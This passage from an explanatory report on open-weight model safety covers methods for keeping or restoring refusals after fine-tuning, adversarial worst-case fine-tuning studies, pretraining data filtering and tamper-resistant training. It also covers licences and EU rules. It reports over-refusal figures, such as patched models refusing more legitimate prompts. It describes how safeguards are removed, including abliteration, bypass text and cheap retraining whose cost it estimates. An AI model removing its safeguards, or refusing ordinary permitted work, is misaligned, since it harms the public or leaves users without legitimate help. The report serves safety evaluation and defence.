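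where *P* keeps only the part of the edit that lies along the starting model's refusal directions. If an edit moves an activation 3 units along those directions and 4 units in others, the penalty is 9*λ*, and the 4 units cost nothing.

Some of the RefusalGuard experiments, unlike PACT's main ones, used only harmless training data. Llama-3.1-8B was trained on maths problems, medical exam questions or general instructions, then tested on AdvBench, another standard set of harmful prompts. With an ordinary low-rank adapter, the attack success rate was 35% to 37%. With RefusalGuard, it was 3.5% to 4.8%, and task accuracy was about 2 percentage points lower. In a harsher test with ten harmful examples, RefusalGuard cut attack success from 70.5% to 0.9%, but maths accuracy was 67% instead of 76%.

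An adapter and an activation edit differ in more than the penalty, so the fairest way to judge the penalty is to compare the same edits at different penalty strengths (*λ*). With no penalty, attack success was 41%. It fell to 12% at *λ* = 0.1 and 7% at *λ* = 0.5, while a measure of usefulness fell from 78.1 to 77.2 and then 74.9. Most of the protection therefore comes from the penalty, and a mild penalty reduces usefulness only slightly.

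However, Cao and colleagues trained the same Llama model on the same kinds of maths and medical questions and found almost no loss of refusals. RefusalGuard may therefore be repairing damage that gentler training would have avoided. RefusalGuard's tests covered five models of 2 to 14 billion parameters. Like PACT's tests, they did not measure over-refusal.

Other training methods have had mixed results. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tested SaLoRA, an adapter restricted to avoid changes that affect safety. After harmless training with SaLoRA, a small Llama model refused 99% of harmful requests, compared with 95% with an ordinary adapter and 82% before training. But when 5% of the training data was harmful, attacks still succeeded 84% of the time. *TamperBench* (2026) tried to reproduce RSN-Tune, which is meant to protect a model by training selected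 "safety neurons". It found no evidence that the method helped against harmless fine-tuning, even with the original code. A company should test any such method on its own model before relying on it.

### Repairing the finished model

A company may have only the finished model, perhaps because someone else trained it. It can then repair the weights with the same kind of edit that abliteration uses to remove refusals, applied in the opposite direction. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, published such a patch in November 2026. For each weight matrix *W* that the patch changes, it adds

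Δ*W* = *λ v* (*v*ᵀ*W*),

where *v* is a direction of length 1, found by subtracting the starting model's average activation on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones. If a layer's output was *y*, it becomes *y* + *λ*(*v*·*y*)*v*. With *λ* = 0.2, the part of the output along *v* grows by a fifth. With *λ* = −1, the same formula would erase it, as abliteration does.

The patch needs no training. For a small model, finding *v* takes a minute or two on one graphics processor. The company can then attach the patch to any model derived from the same starting model, or remove it. Han and Takahashi tested their main version on 20 models and 15 public benchmarks. Each cell below gives the rate for the starting model, then the average rates for its derivatives without and with the patch.

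| Starting model | Harmful requests answered | Harmful cyber requests answered | Legitimate requests refused | General knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B (8 derivatives) | 44%, 49%, 41% | 39%, 44%, 41% | 73%, 70%, 72% | 17%, 7%, 7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B (4) | 36%, 35%, 32% | 38%, 40%, 31% | 54%, 74%, 76% | 31%, 22%, 23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (4) | 35%, 34%, 33% | 25%, 33%, 30% | 65%, 69%, 73% | 37%, 23%, 25% |
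| Qwen3.5-27B (4) | 45%, 47%, 42% | 34%, 33%, 30% | 55%, 59%, 67% | 51%, 43%, 41% |

In every group, the patch reduced harmful answers but increased over-refusal, which rose most in the largest models. Over-refusal rates were high to begin with, partly because many of the legitimate prompts look dangerous and the system prompt told every model to refuse unsafe requests. For a company whose customers ask sensitive questions, the added refusals could easily outweigh the reduction in harmful answers.

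Results also varied between models, which the averages don't show. Three of the small Llama derivatives got worse overall, including one built for cybersecurity. For one of the three, over-refusal rose 4.8 points with one set of harmless prompts used to compute *v*, but fell 1.2 points with a different set. The scores are uncertain because the three judging models all agreed on only 22% of answers, and relying on one judge could change a measured safety gain into a loss.

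*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* proposes a more selective repair called SPECTRA:

*W*′ = *W* + *α r r*ᵀ*ΠW*.

Here *r* is the starting model's refusal direction, *α* sets the strength, and *Π* keeps only the part of the layer's output that is most active on harmful prompts. An ordinary request should produce little output in that part, so the edit should barely affect it. Taking the direction from the starting model made the repair more effective in a test of a simpler version without *Π*. GCG, an automated attack that adds optimised text to a request, succeeded 31% of the time on a medical model before the repair. The repair cut this rate to 4% with the starting model's direction, but only to 25% with the medical model's own.

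| Adapted model | Harmful requests in its field answered, before and after | Specialist test score, before and after | Change in false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, medical | 28.8%, 11.6% | 77.5, 77.5 | +0.2 points |
| Llama-2-7B, law | 17.0%, 6.5% | 65.2, 63.0 | −0.8 points |
| Llama-2-7B, finance | 8.5%, 7.1% | 66.7, 70.0 | +0.1 points |
| Gemma-2-9B, medical | 20.0%, 5.4% | 95.5, 95.5 | +0.3 points |
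| Gemma-2-9B, finance | 71.8%, 7.0% | 68.0, 66.7 | +1.3 points |

Only the Gemma finance model had stopped refusing many plain, general harmful requests. It answered 21% of them before the repair and none afterwards, but its score on one general reading test fell by 5 points. The small changes in false refusals offer limited reassurance, because the researchers measured them on 1,000 everyday instructions, few of which a model would be likely to refuse. They also adjusted the settings for each model, and a company would have to do the same.

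### Limits of these methods

All of these methods depend on the company wanting to keep refusals. A company that doesn't can skip them, and anyone who gets the weights can undo them. Han and Takahashi warn that people could reverse a published safety direction to weaken refusals. Safeguards meant to resist users who don't want them have to come from the original developer.

PACT, RefusalGuard and the two repairs also aim to match the starting model's policy, whether or not it suits the company. They might preserve a Chinese model's political censorship along with its safety refusals. EdgeRunner's model kept gpt-oss-20b's refusals of military questions through training, which the company didn't want.

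These methods also can't supply a policy that the starting model never learned. Strengthening a refusal direction may make a model refuse more of the requests that it already represents as harmful, which could be why some patched models refused more than their starting models. But it can't teach GLM-5.2 which exploit tasks are authorised. New refusals need new training examples, which can also change how the model responds to other requests. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful political requests. The model then refused 85% of them, up from 9%, and its unsafe answers to other harmful requests nearly disappeared, but it also refused 74% of XSTest's safe prompts, up from 2%.

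Researchers tested PACT and RefusalGuard only with supervised fine-tuning. A company that trains a trillion-parameter agent by reinforcement learning, as Cursor did, has little evidence that either would work.

### Filters around the model

A company that hosts its model can also use a filter to enforce a rule the model never learned. Meta's Llama Guard 3, a downloadable model that Wang and colleagues used to judge answers, can serve as the filter.

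Filtering adds computation to every request, whereas safety examples add none once training is over. A badly set filter can also block legitimate work, as Hugging Face's investigators found. For some risks, limiting what the model can do is more reliable than filtering or safety examples. For example, if a customer-support model can't change an account until separate software has checked the customer's identity, an impostor gains much less by getting the model to comply.

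### A release test, worked through

Suppose a phone company fine-tunes an 8-billion-parameter chat model on 20,000 old support conversations. Before training, it runs the customers' questions through the starting model, which refuses 500 of them, mostly about unlocking phones and recovering accounts. The company wants the model to answer those questions, so it can't just delete them from the training data, but their number is a sign that training may weaken other refusals.

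The company writes 400 pairs of prompts. In one pair, a customer asks how to move their own number to a new SIM card, and another asks how to move an ex-partner's number without the ex-partner knowing. Some pairs cover general dangers such as weapons and malware. The company writes another 400 pairs of the same kinds and sets them aside for a final test.

*Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) used a test of similar size, with 420 harmful and 350 harmless prompts. Its judge was a language model from a different family than the model under test. The phone company also uses a judge from another family, and its staff check a sample of the judgments. It keeps the system prompt and settings the same for every version and switches off its filters to test the weights alone.

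The company sets its thresholds before training. The model's refusal rate on harmful prompts may fall by at most 5 points, the rate at which it gives useful help with those prompts may rise by at most 3 points, and its over-refusal rate may rise by at most 5 points. The upper end of the 95% interval for each change must be within its limit. The model must also answer at least 85% of a set of support questions correctly. These limits are a business decision, and a company whose model handles more dangerous requests should set stricter ones.

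| Version | Harmful prompts refused, of 400 | Harmful prompts given useful help | Legitimate prompts refused, of 400 | Support questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 360 | 12 | 32 | 71% |
| First tuned version | 312 | 30 | 24 | 88% |
| Retrained with safety examples | 366 | 9 | 76 | 87% |
| Retrained with safety examples and legitimate look-alikes | 354 | 13 | 36 | 87% |

The first version handles support well but fails the refusal test. The starting model refused 60 harmful prompts that the tuned model didn't, and the tuned model refused 12 that the starting model didn't, so the refusal rate fell by 12 percentage points, with an interval of 8 to 16. The company retrains from the starting model and adds 200 examples of refusals, all for harmful requests that the starting model answers and none taken from the test. This restores the refusals, but the model now also refuses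 customers who want to move their own numbers. Adding 200 legitimate requests that resemble the harmful ones prevents most of these mistaken refusals.

The company has used the same prompts to choose among three versions, so the last one may look better than it is. It therefore runs that version and the starting model on the 400 pairs it set aside. The starting model refuses 17 harmful prompts that the tuned model does not, and the tuned model refuses 9 that the starting model does not. This is a net loss of 2 points, with an interval from a gain of 0.5 to a loss of 4.5. Over-refusal rises by 1 point, with an upper end of 3.3, and useful harmful help rises by half a point, with an upper end of 2.2. The model narrowly passes. With 200 pairs and the same proportions, the loss of refusals could have been as large as 5.5 points, and the company would have had to write more prompts or hold the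 model back.

If the model had failed, the company could have tried a lower learning rate, a weight repair or another starting model, and then tested the result on fresh prompts. If only one kind of request had been the problem, such as SIM transfers, it could have added a filter for those requests and tested the whole service. It would have kept its old support system running until a version passed.

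The company tests the exact file it will deploy, after any merging or compression. It repeats the test whenever it retrains, since even a different random seed can change how much the model refuses.

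## What original developers change in their models before release

If the phone company's model fails its release test, the company can keep its old system running and train the model again. The developer of an open-weight model can retrain it this way only until it publishes the weights. After that, other people decide how to train the model, and some want to remove its safeguards. Developers who expect this have tried to find out in advance how dangerous others could make a model, and to change the model so that retraining it achieves less.

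### Testing the worst case

Developers of open-weight models have often estimated the harm a release might do from how often the model refuses unsafe prompts. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) object that this measures only the released version, which a determined attacker can retrain. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, they fine-tuned the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as dangerous as they could make it, to find out what an attacker could achieve.

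OpenAI's researchers imagined a skilled group with its own specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, able to train an existing model further but not to build one as good from scratch. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning system, which few outsiders could match. One round of training rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell to nearly zero with no loss of general ability. Other training aimed to make it better at hacking and at biology, where it could use a web browser.

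Refusals had hidden much of gpt-oss's ability in biology. On one set of questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. The retrained version beat the human experts' score of about 20%, but it was worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

Training for hacking achieved much less. The team trained the model on 264 puzzles from security competitions, in which contestants break into deliberately vulnerable programs. Scores on a separate set of professional-level puzzles rose slightly, but chance could explain the increase. In simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so the team had no refusals to remove. Most of the failures came from the models' general weaknesses as agents, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving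 up too soon.

OpenAI based its conclusion on a comparison with o3, a hosted model it had already judged to be below its "High" level of dangerous capability. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. The retrained gpt-oss was one point better than o3 on one of four biology tests, worse on the other three, and no better at hacking. It should therefore be below the High level too. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* reports that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed.

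Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking to see how much its release would add to what people could already download. On most of the biology tests, at least one of these models scored about as well as the released gpt-oss. The retrained gpt-oss was generally the strongest of the open models, but the team had not retrained the others, so the comparison probably overstates its lead. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

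The study is far more informative than a refusal rate, but its conclusion holds only if OpenAI trained the model about as well as an attacker would. The team gives reasons why it may not have: its training sets were small, its tools were simple, and it did not try to restore the hazardous text that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining. The hacking result also may not hold for other models. A year later, Z.ai used post-training alone to more than double GLM-5.2's score for building exploits.

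Wallace and colleagues acknowledge another weakness of comparing a model only with those already available. Each release may add little danger even as a series of them adds a great deal. They recommend that developers also consider how dangerous a model is in absolute terms.

Casper and colleagues argue that judging the real risk of a release requires testing tampered versions of the model. FAR.AI's toolkit lets outsiders run part of such a test. News coverage of two much stronger open-weight models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, does not mention any attempt by their developers to retrain them for harm before release.

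### Filtering the pretraining data

Data filtering leaves hazardous material out of training, which limits what a model can do but doesn't protect its refusals. A retailer that fine-tunes a filtered model on customer chats could still weaken its refusals by accident, but the model would be less able to provide hazardous information.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering training data by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They first had a language model compile a list of suspicious terms from about 24,000 documents related to biological threats. More than 90% of the training documents contained too few of these terms to need further checking. A small classifier, trained partly on expert-labelled examples, could judge the rest.

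The strictest version of the filter skipped the classifier and dropped every document the list flagged. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main pretraining set and 9.4% in a more selective set used at the end. Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

The researchers tested the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but not itself dangerous. The unfiltered model answered about half correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The filtered models knew much less of this material, and the researchers detected no loss of unrelated abilities.

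The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the filtered-out material by fine-tuning them on text about biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models whose safeguards were added after pretraining.

A likely reason is that safety training mostly leaves a model's knowledge in place. O'Brien and colleagues quote work by Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" around existing abilities, and that a little more training can revive the abilities the wrapper hides. If a model never learned the material, an attacker has to teach it from the beginning.

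O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt, where a search tool might place it. The models were small and weak by current standards, and multiple-choice answers are a limited guide to whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

OpenAI filtered hazardous text out of gpt-oss's training data and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut, after training both to stop refusing. gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict, so halving the datasets seems to have had little effect.

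The two results are compatible. A model can learn a subject from half the usual number of documents, and O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly every document they could identify. Casper and colleagues conclude that the effect of filtering depends on how developers do it. They add that filtering seems to work for whole fields of science or engineering, but less well for narrow scientific topics or general tendencies such as toxicity.

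### The data that Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, Moonshot AI became one of the few companies to filter a leading open-weight model and publish a comparison with an unfiltered version. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with substantially more post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot saw the model get steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as this training increased. The company traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning.

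Moonshot removed both kinds of data from the version it planned to release and kept the general coding tasks. It did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026).

To measure the effect, Moonshot used its own test of recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had up to three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives results for four models. The last column is calculated from the reported percentages.

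| Model | Tasks solved | Equivalent, out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, unfiltered | 90.5% | 19 |

All four percentages correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 21, so the test probably had 21 tasks or a small multiple of that. If it had 21, removing the data lowered the model's score by two tasks, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The rise from 7 tasks to 17 between Kimi K3 and the released K3.1 Pro is much harder to explain by chance.

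With the security data removed, the model still gained 48 percentage points, compared with 57 for the unfiltered version. That gain is more important than the filter's effect because it helps to show whether coding practice also teaches hacking. The filter may have missed some security material, but general coding practice probably explains much of the gain.

Neither Maier nor the news reports mention a test in which Moonshot retrained the filtered model on security data. Without such a test, the 81.0% describes only the model as Moonshot released it. Retraining may also undo the filtering more easily than in *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues filtered their models' training data from the start, but Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on Kimi K3, so the new model probably kept whatever K3 had already learned about security.

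### How willing and how able Kimi K3.1 Pro is

TechNode reported on 5 November that Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were available (*Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Four days later, FAR.AI published *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, a test of the model's refusals by Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026). The model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, but gave harmful help with as many as 99.4% of the requests once they had bypassed its safeguards.

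The bypass taught the model nothing, so compliance rose because the model became more willing to help. This increase doesn't show how much hacking ability Moonshot removed, because a model can agree to write an exploit and then write one that doesn't work. The filtered and unfiltered versions might agree equally often. Measuring the loss of ability requires getting both versions to comply and comparing the quality of their work. Outsiders can't do this because Moonshot published only the filtered version's weights.

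FAR.AI's toolkit scores a model by multiplying its ability by its willingness, which gives a rough idea of how much each safeguard contributes. If the released model's ability is 0.81, its score is 0.81 × 0.003 = 0.002 while its refusals work and 0.81 × 0.994 = 0.81 after the bypass. The unfiltered version would score 0.905 × 0.994 = 0.90 after the same bypass. The refusals therefore keep the score near zero until someone bypasses them, after which the filtered model scores about a tenth lower than the unfiltered one. These scores are only illustrative because the compliance figures also cover chemistry and biology.

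AISI later tested how well the released model could attack three simulated networks, which had stronger defences than those in its earlier tests. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the results with those of Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June 2026. On a network representing a small company that follows basic security guidance, Kimi completed the whole attack in three of ten runs and Mythos 5 in two, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Neither model completed the attack on the hardest network.

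Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's cyber tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* that AISI ran Kimi as released, through Moonshot's service, but switched off Mythos 5's safeguards. Like GLM-5.2, Kimi seems to refuse openly malicious requests but not technical tasks.

According to Maier, Moonshot justified the release by saying that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. In AISI's tests, K3.1 Pro roughly matched a closed model released about four months earlier, though there were too few runs to tell which was better. Moonshot's rule also sets no fixed limit on how dangerous an open model can be, because it allows open models to become more dangerous as fast as closed ones do. AISI reports that the lag between open and closed models has stayed about the same while open models have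 become more capable.

### Delaying the weights

Z.ai, by contrast, deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws, then relied on the two-week delay during which selected security partners tested it. It also published the model's hacking scores. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, well below Claude Mythos 5 (78.0%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (76.5%).

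A delay lets partners use the model to find flaws in their own software before attackers have it, and the developer can still change its plans if the partners discover something alarming. Casper and colleagues recommend this kind of staged release because a developer can learn how people use a model while it still controls access. But two weeks is short for a hospital or a small software project that needs to find a flaw, write a fix and get it installed, and the delay doesn't help defenders who aren't partners.

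The delay also left GLM-5.3's hacking skill intact. Z.ai strengthened the model's refusals during the delay, but Anthropic's researchers later got past them and Abliteration removed most of them. Moonshot, by contrast, at least tried to make K3.1 Pro less skilled at hacking before releasing it.

Moonshot also released its weights nearly two weeks after its announcement, so a developer can combine a delay with filtering. Tencent also chose to reduce hacking ability in its model Hy4. To tell whether Tencent removed more of that ability than Moonshot did, an evaluator would need scores for Hy4 with and without the reduction, on a test much larger than Moonshot's.

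### Training a model to resist retraining

Tamper-resistant training tries to produce weights that stay safe after someone else has trained them. Ordinary safety training considers only how the model behaves now. The tamper-resistant kind also simulates attacks during training and looks for weights that minimise

*L*(keep) − *λ* × average over attacks of *L*(harm after attack).

*L*(keep) is the model's error on ordinary tasks, and *L*(harm after attack) is its error on harmful tasks after a simulated attacker has fine-tuned it. The minus sign makes training favour a large error on the harmful tasks, and *λ* sets how much weight that error gets.

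Suppose, with invented figures, that two versions of a model both have an error of 3.0 on harmful tasks. After 100 steps of hostile fine-tuning, the error falls to 1.0 in one version and 2.8 in the other. Both would appear equally safe if tested as released, but tamper-resistant training would favour the version whose error fell only to 2.8.

TAR, a method by Tamirisa and colleagues, includes simulated attacks in each round of training. This takes a lot of computation, and a real attacker may do something the simulation did not cover. O'Brien and colleagues chose not to use TAR, citing two earlier studies in which it resisted fine-tuning poorly, made the model's writing less fluent and damaged abilities it was meant to preserve.

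They instead compared their filter with circuit breaking, which scrambles how a model processes harmful text. If *h* is the original model's internal state and *h*′ is the retrained model's, circuit breaking minimises a combination of

average over harmless text of ‖*h*′ − *h*‖ and average over harmful text of max(0, cos(*h*′, *h*)).

The first quantity keeps the model's processing of harmless text the same. The second reaches zero when *h*′ is at right angles to *h*, so the model can no longer process the harmful text as it did before. O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal state to provoke bad answers and then trains the model not to give them.

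In the studies that O'Brien and colleagues review, attackers could consistently undo these methods within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, and often far fewer. Most of the knowledge probably remains in the weights, so a short round of training can restore access to it.

Circuit breaking may still be worth adding to a filtered model. O'Brien and colleagues found that it helped against attacks in which someone supplies the missing information in the prompt, which are the main weakness of filtering. But no defence or combination of defences they tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information.

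Tamper resistance could also inconvenience companies that choose open weights so they can adapt them in good faith. A model that resists harmful training might also be slower to learn legitimate work in related subjects. A developer would need to test both how well the model resists harmful training and how easily it learns legitimate work before release.

### Does removing ability work?

Because refusals are so easy to remove, developers could remove dangerous knowledge from the model instead. This is a good plan only if they can separate that knowledge from the rest, if the model is still useful without it, and if restoring it takes more effort than attackers are willing to make.

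*Deep Ignorance* supports the idea that dangerous knowledge in biology can be separated from other knowledge. The relevant documents use distinctive words, and simple tools found enough of them to make a large difference. But the separation was far from clean. In the final training set, the word list flagged 9.4% of documents, while the filter that added a classifier removed only 5.0%, so the classifier passed nearly half of the flagged documents as acceptable.

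Hacking is a much harder case because it overlaps so much with ordinary programming. Casper and colleagues list it as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities as closely connected as attacking and defending software. Kimi K3.1 Pro's results suggest that filtering as light as Moonshot's may not, since the model kept more than four-fifths of its improvement on the exploit test. A developer could filter out much more code, but that would also weaken the programming skills that most of its customers want.

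O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering caused no loss of unrelated abilities. A filtered model can clearly still be excellent at coding. By Moonshot's figures, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Neither Constantin nor Maier gives a Terminal-Bench score for the unfiltered version, so it is not clear whether filtering made K3.1 Pro slightly worse at coding.

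People who work in the filtered field are the most likely to notice the loss. For example, the biology questions in *Deep Ignorance* cover viral vectors, which some vaccines and gene therapies depend on. A laboratory working on those would find the filtered model less helpful, but tests of unrelated abilities would not detect this.

A model that solves fewer exploit tasks is also less useful to security teams. Moonshot argues that open-weight models help defenders, for instance by checking old software that rarely gets a security review. If Moonshot's filter worked as intended, it removed some of that benefit. But attackers can switch to DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, which did slightly better than the released Kimi on Moonshot's test.

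Defenders can also switch models, and some can get vetted access to stronger closed ones, so filtering may not hinder them much. Developers could check this by separately testing how well a filtered model finds, fixes and exploits flaws. A filter that lowered the exploit score by 30 points and the other two by 2 would be well worth having, and much easier to justify than one that lowered all three equally.

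The price of relearning is where filtering has its best result, the 300 million tokens that the *Deep Ignorance* models withstood. But that much training is cheap. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token:

6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations.

An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI processor, could do this training on 300 million tokens in about nine hours at 40% of its rated speed. At $3 an hour, the attack would cost less than $30. An attacker with $10,000 could afford several hundred times as much computing, but finding enough relevant text would be a bigger obstacle. For a larger model such as Kimi K2.5, which uses 32 billion parameters per token, the same training would take about 40 processor-hours at that speed, spread across many machines. That would still cost only about $120.

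OpenAI's study is more reassuring. A team with some of the best training methods in the world and a notional budget of over a million dollars could not make gpt-oss better at hacking than o3. But gpt-oss lacked general skill as an agent, which is difficult to add, and K3.1 Pro already has plenty of it. Someone who wanted to undo Moonshot's filtering would only have to close a gap of about two tasks out of 21.

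An attacker may not have to pay for retraining. A security company might train K3.1 Pro on the kind of data that Moonshot removed and publish the result for anyone to download, or a criminal group might retrain the model and share its copy. The cost of retraining therefore protects the public only if it is too high for everyone who might release the result, including well-funded companies with good intentions.

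Moonshot has trained both the filtered and unfiltered versions, so it is well placed to measure the cost of restoring the missing skill. It could retrain the filtered model on increasing amounts of security data and report how much it spent before that model matched the unfiltered one. An expert needed less than $500 of computing to remove nearly all of Kimi K2.5's refusals. If restoring the skill costs about the same, the filter adds very little protection.

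## Licences, laws and responsibility for an adapted model

Moonshot can't retrain or recall copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro that others have downloaded but, like any developer, it can publish a model under a licence that sets conditions on its use. Governments can also impose duties on the developer, the company that adapts the model or the service that hosts it.

### What the licences forbid

The table compares the terms of four widely adapted model families.

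| | Llama 3.1 and 4 | Kimi K2 series | Qwen3 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Meta's own | MIT with one added term | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 and a short usage policy |
| Forbidden uses | A long list, including military use, espionage and malware | None | None | Anything illegal |
| Limit on large companies | Must ask Meta for a licence if they had over 700 million monthly users when the model came out | None | None | None |
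| Attribution | Must display "Built with Llama" | Must display "Kimi K2" above a set number of users or amount of revenue | Must keep the licence and notices in copies passed on | Same as Qwen3 |
| Adapted models | Allowed, with names that begin with "Llama" | Allowed | Allowed, with changed files marked | Same as Qwen3 |

Licence terms can change between versions, so a company needs to check the licence of the exact model it downloads. Meinhardt and colleagues find that Chinese developers have moved towards more permissive licences. In 2024 Alibaba limited its 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to research, but a year later it released Qwen3 under Apache 2.0, which allows almost any use. DeepSeek's licence for V3 restricted redistribution and large-scale commercial use and banned military use. The MIT licence that DeepSeek chose for R1 has none of these limits.

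Meta's naming rule is why the full names of Cisco's security models begin with "Llama-3.1". The rule also helps evaluators, who can tell from the name which family to compare an adapted model with. If Cursor had built Composer 2 on Qwen3, the Apache 2.0 licence would not have required it to tell customers or evaluators anything. That licence's notice requirements apply when a company passes on copies of a model, and Cursor only lets customers use Composer 2 through its own product.

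None of these licences requires an adapting company to test whether its training has weakened the model's refusals. Since Llama 3.2, Meta's use policy has banned deliberately removing a model's safety measures, which seems to cover abliteration. A company that weakens refusals by accident does not break that rule.

### What a developer can enforce

To enforce a licence, the model's developer has to discover the breach, show that the product contains its model, and sue in a court that the other side will obey. The first two steps are hard when a company runs the model on its own servers under another name. Moonshot's attribution term became an issue for Cursor only because a developer intercepted the editor's traffic.

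The legal basis for these licences is also uncertain. A licence can work as a contract, but a contract binds only those who accept it, and someone who gets the weights from a third party may never have accepted it. Copyright would bind anyone who copies the weights, but courts have not settled whether it covers them. Copyright usually protects works with a human author, and a training program sets the weights automatically.

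Even a developer that wins a licence dispute may gain little. If a company breaks the terms of Meta's licence, the licence ends and the company must delete the model, but Meta can't search the company's machines for copies. OpenAI has even less power over gpt-oss, because Apache 2.0 grants a permanent copyright licence that OpenAI can't withdraw when it dislikes what someone builds.

Licences work best against companies that operate publicly and have customers or a reputation to lose. Cursor admitted its omission within days and named Kimi K2.5 in its next announcement. An intelligence service that runs a model offline, as Mali's does with the local models in Lakana 360, has no such reason to comply, and the developer may never find out which model it uses.

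### The Chinese military model built on Llama

In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had built a military chat model, ChatBIT, on an early 13-billion-parameter version of Llama, despite Meta's ban on military use. Some of them worked at institutes under the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science. In a paper published that June, the researchers described training the model on about 100,000 records of military dialogue so that it could gather intelligence and answer questions for operational decisions. They wrote that it outperformed some models that were about 90% as capable as GPT-4, but did not explain how they had measured this.

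Meta replied that any use of its models by the Chinese military was unauthorised and violated its acceptable use policy. It added that a single, outdated version of an American model hardly mattered when China was investing heavily in its own AI. Meta could not take the weights back, and it did not announce any legal action against the researchers.

A few days later, Meta said it was making Llama available to US government agencies, including those working on defence, and to contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir. It made similar exceptions for agencies in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. These organisations needed Meta's permission because they intended to respect the licence, so in practice the ban had constrained American defence contractors more than the Chinese military.

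The case is weaker evidence about what the model could do. Reuters did not establish that anyone had put ChatBIT into service, and 100,000 records is a small dataset. Reuters reported no refusal rates, so it is unclear whether the training weakened Llama's refusals or whether Llama would have answered such questions anyway.

### The EU's compute threshold

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose AI model must document the model, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission explained when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider too. If *B* is the compute used to train the original model and *M* is the compute used to modify it, the company becomes a provider when

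*M*/*B* > 1/3.

If the company can't find out or estimate *B*, it instead uses 10²⁵ operations for models that the Act classes as having "systemic risk" and 10²³ for other general-purpose models. The new provider's duties cover only its own modification. For example, it would have to document the data and training it added, but not the original developer's.

These duties took effect in August 2025. The Act, as adopted, lets the Commission enforce them from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

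Composer 2 is a useful test because Cursor put its own share of the total compute at about three-quarters, with Moonshot's model accounting for the rest. With total compute *T*, that gives

*M*/*B* = 0.75*T* / 0.25*T* = 3,

which is nine times the threshold. Cursor would therefore count as a provider if Composer 2 is general-purpose, though it might argue that a coding model is too specialised for that.

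The ratio is meaningful only if both shares count the same kind of compute. If Cursor counted the compute its model used to write answers during reinforcement learning, while its figure for Kimi covered only pretraining, the true ratio would be lower. But it would have to be nine times lower to bring Cursor under the threshold.

The claim may have a larger consequence. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations in total. Moonshot reports training Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens and adding about 15 trillion more for K2.5. Using the same rule of thumb as before, that comes to

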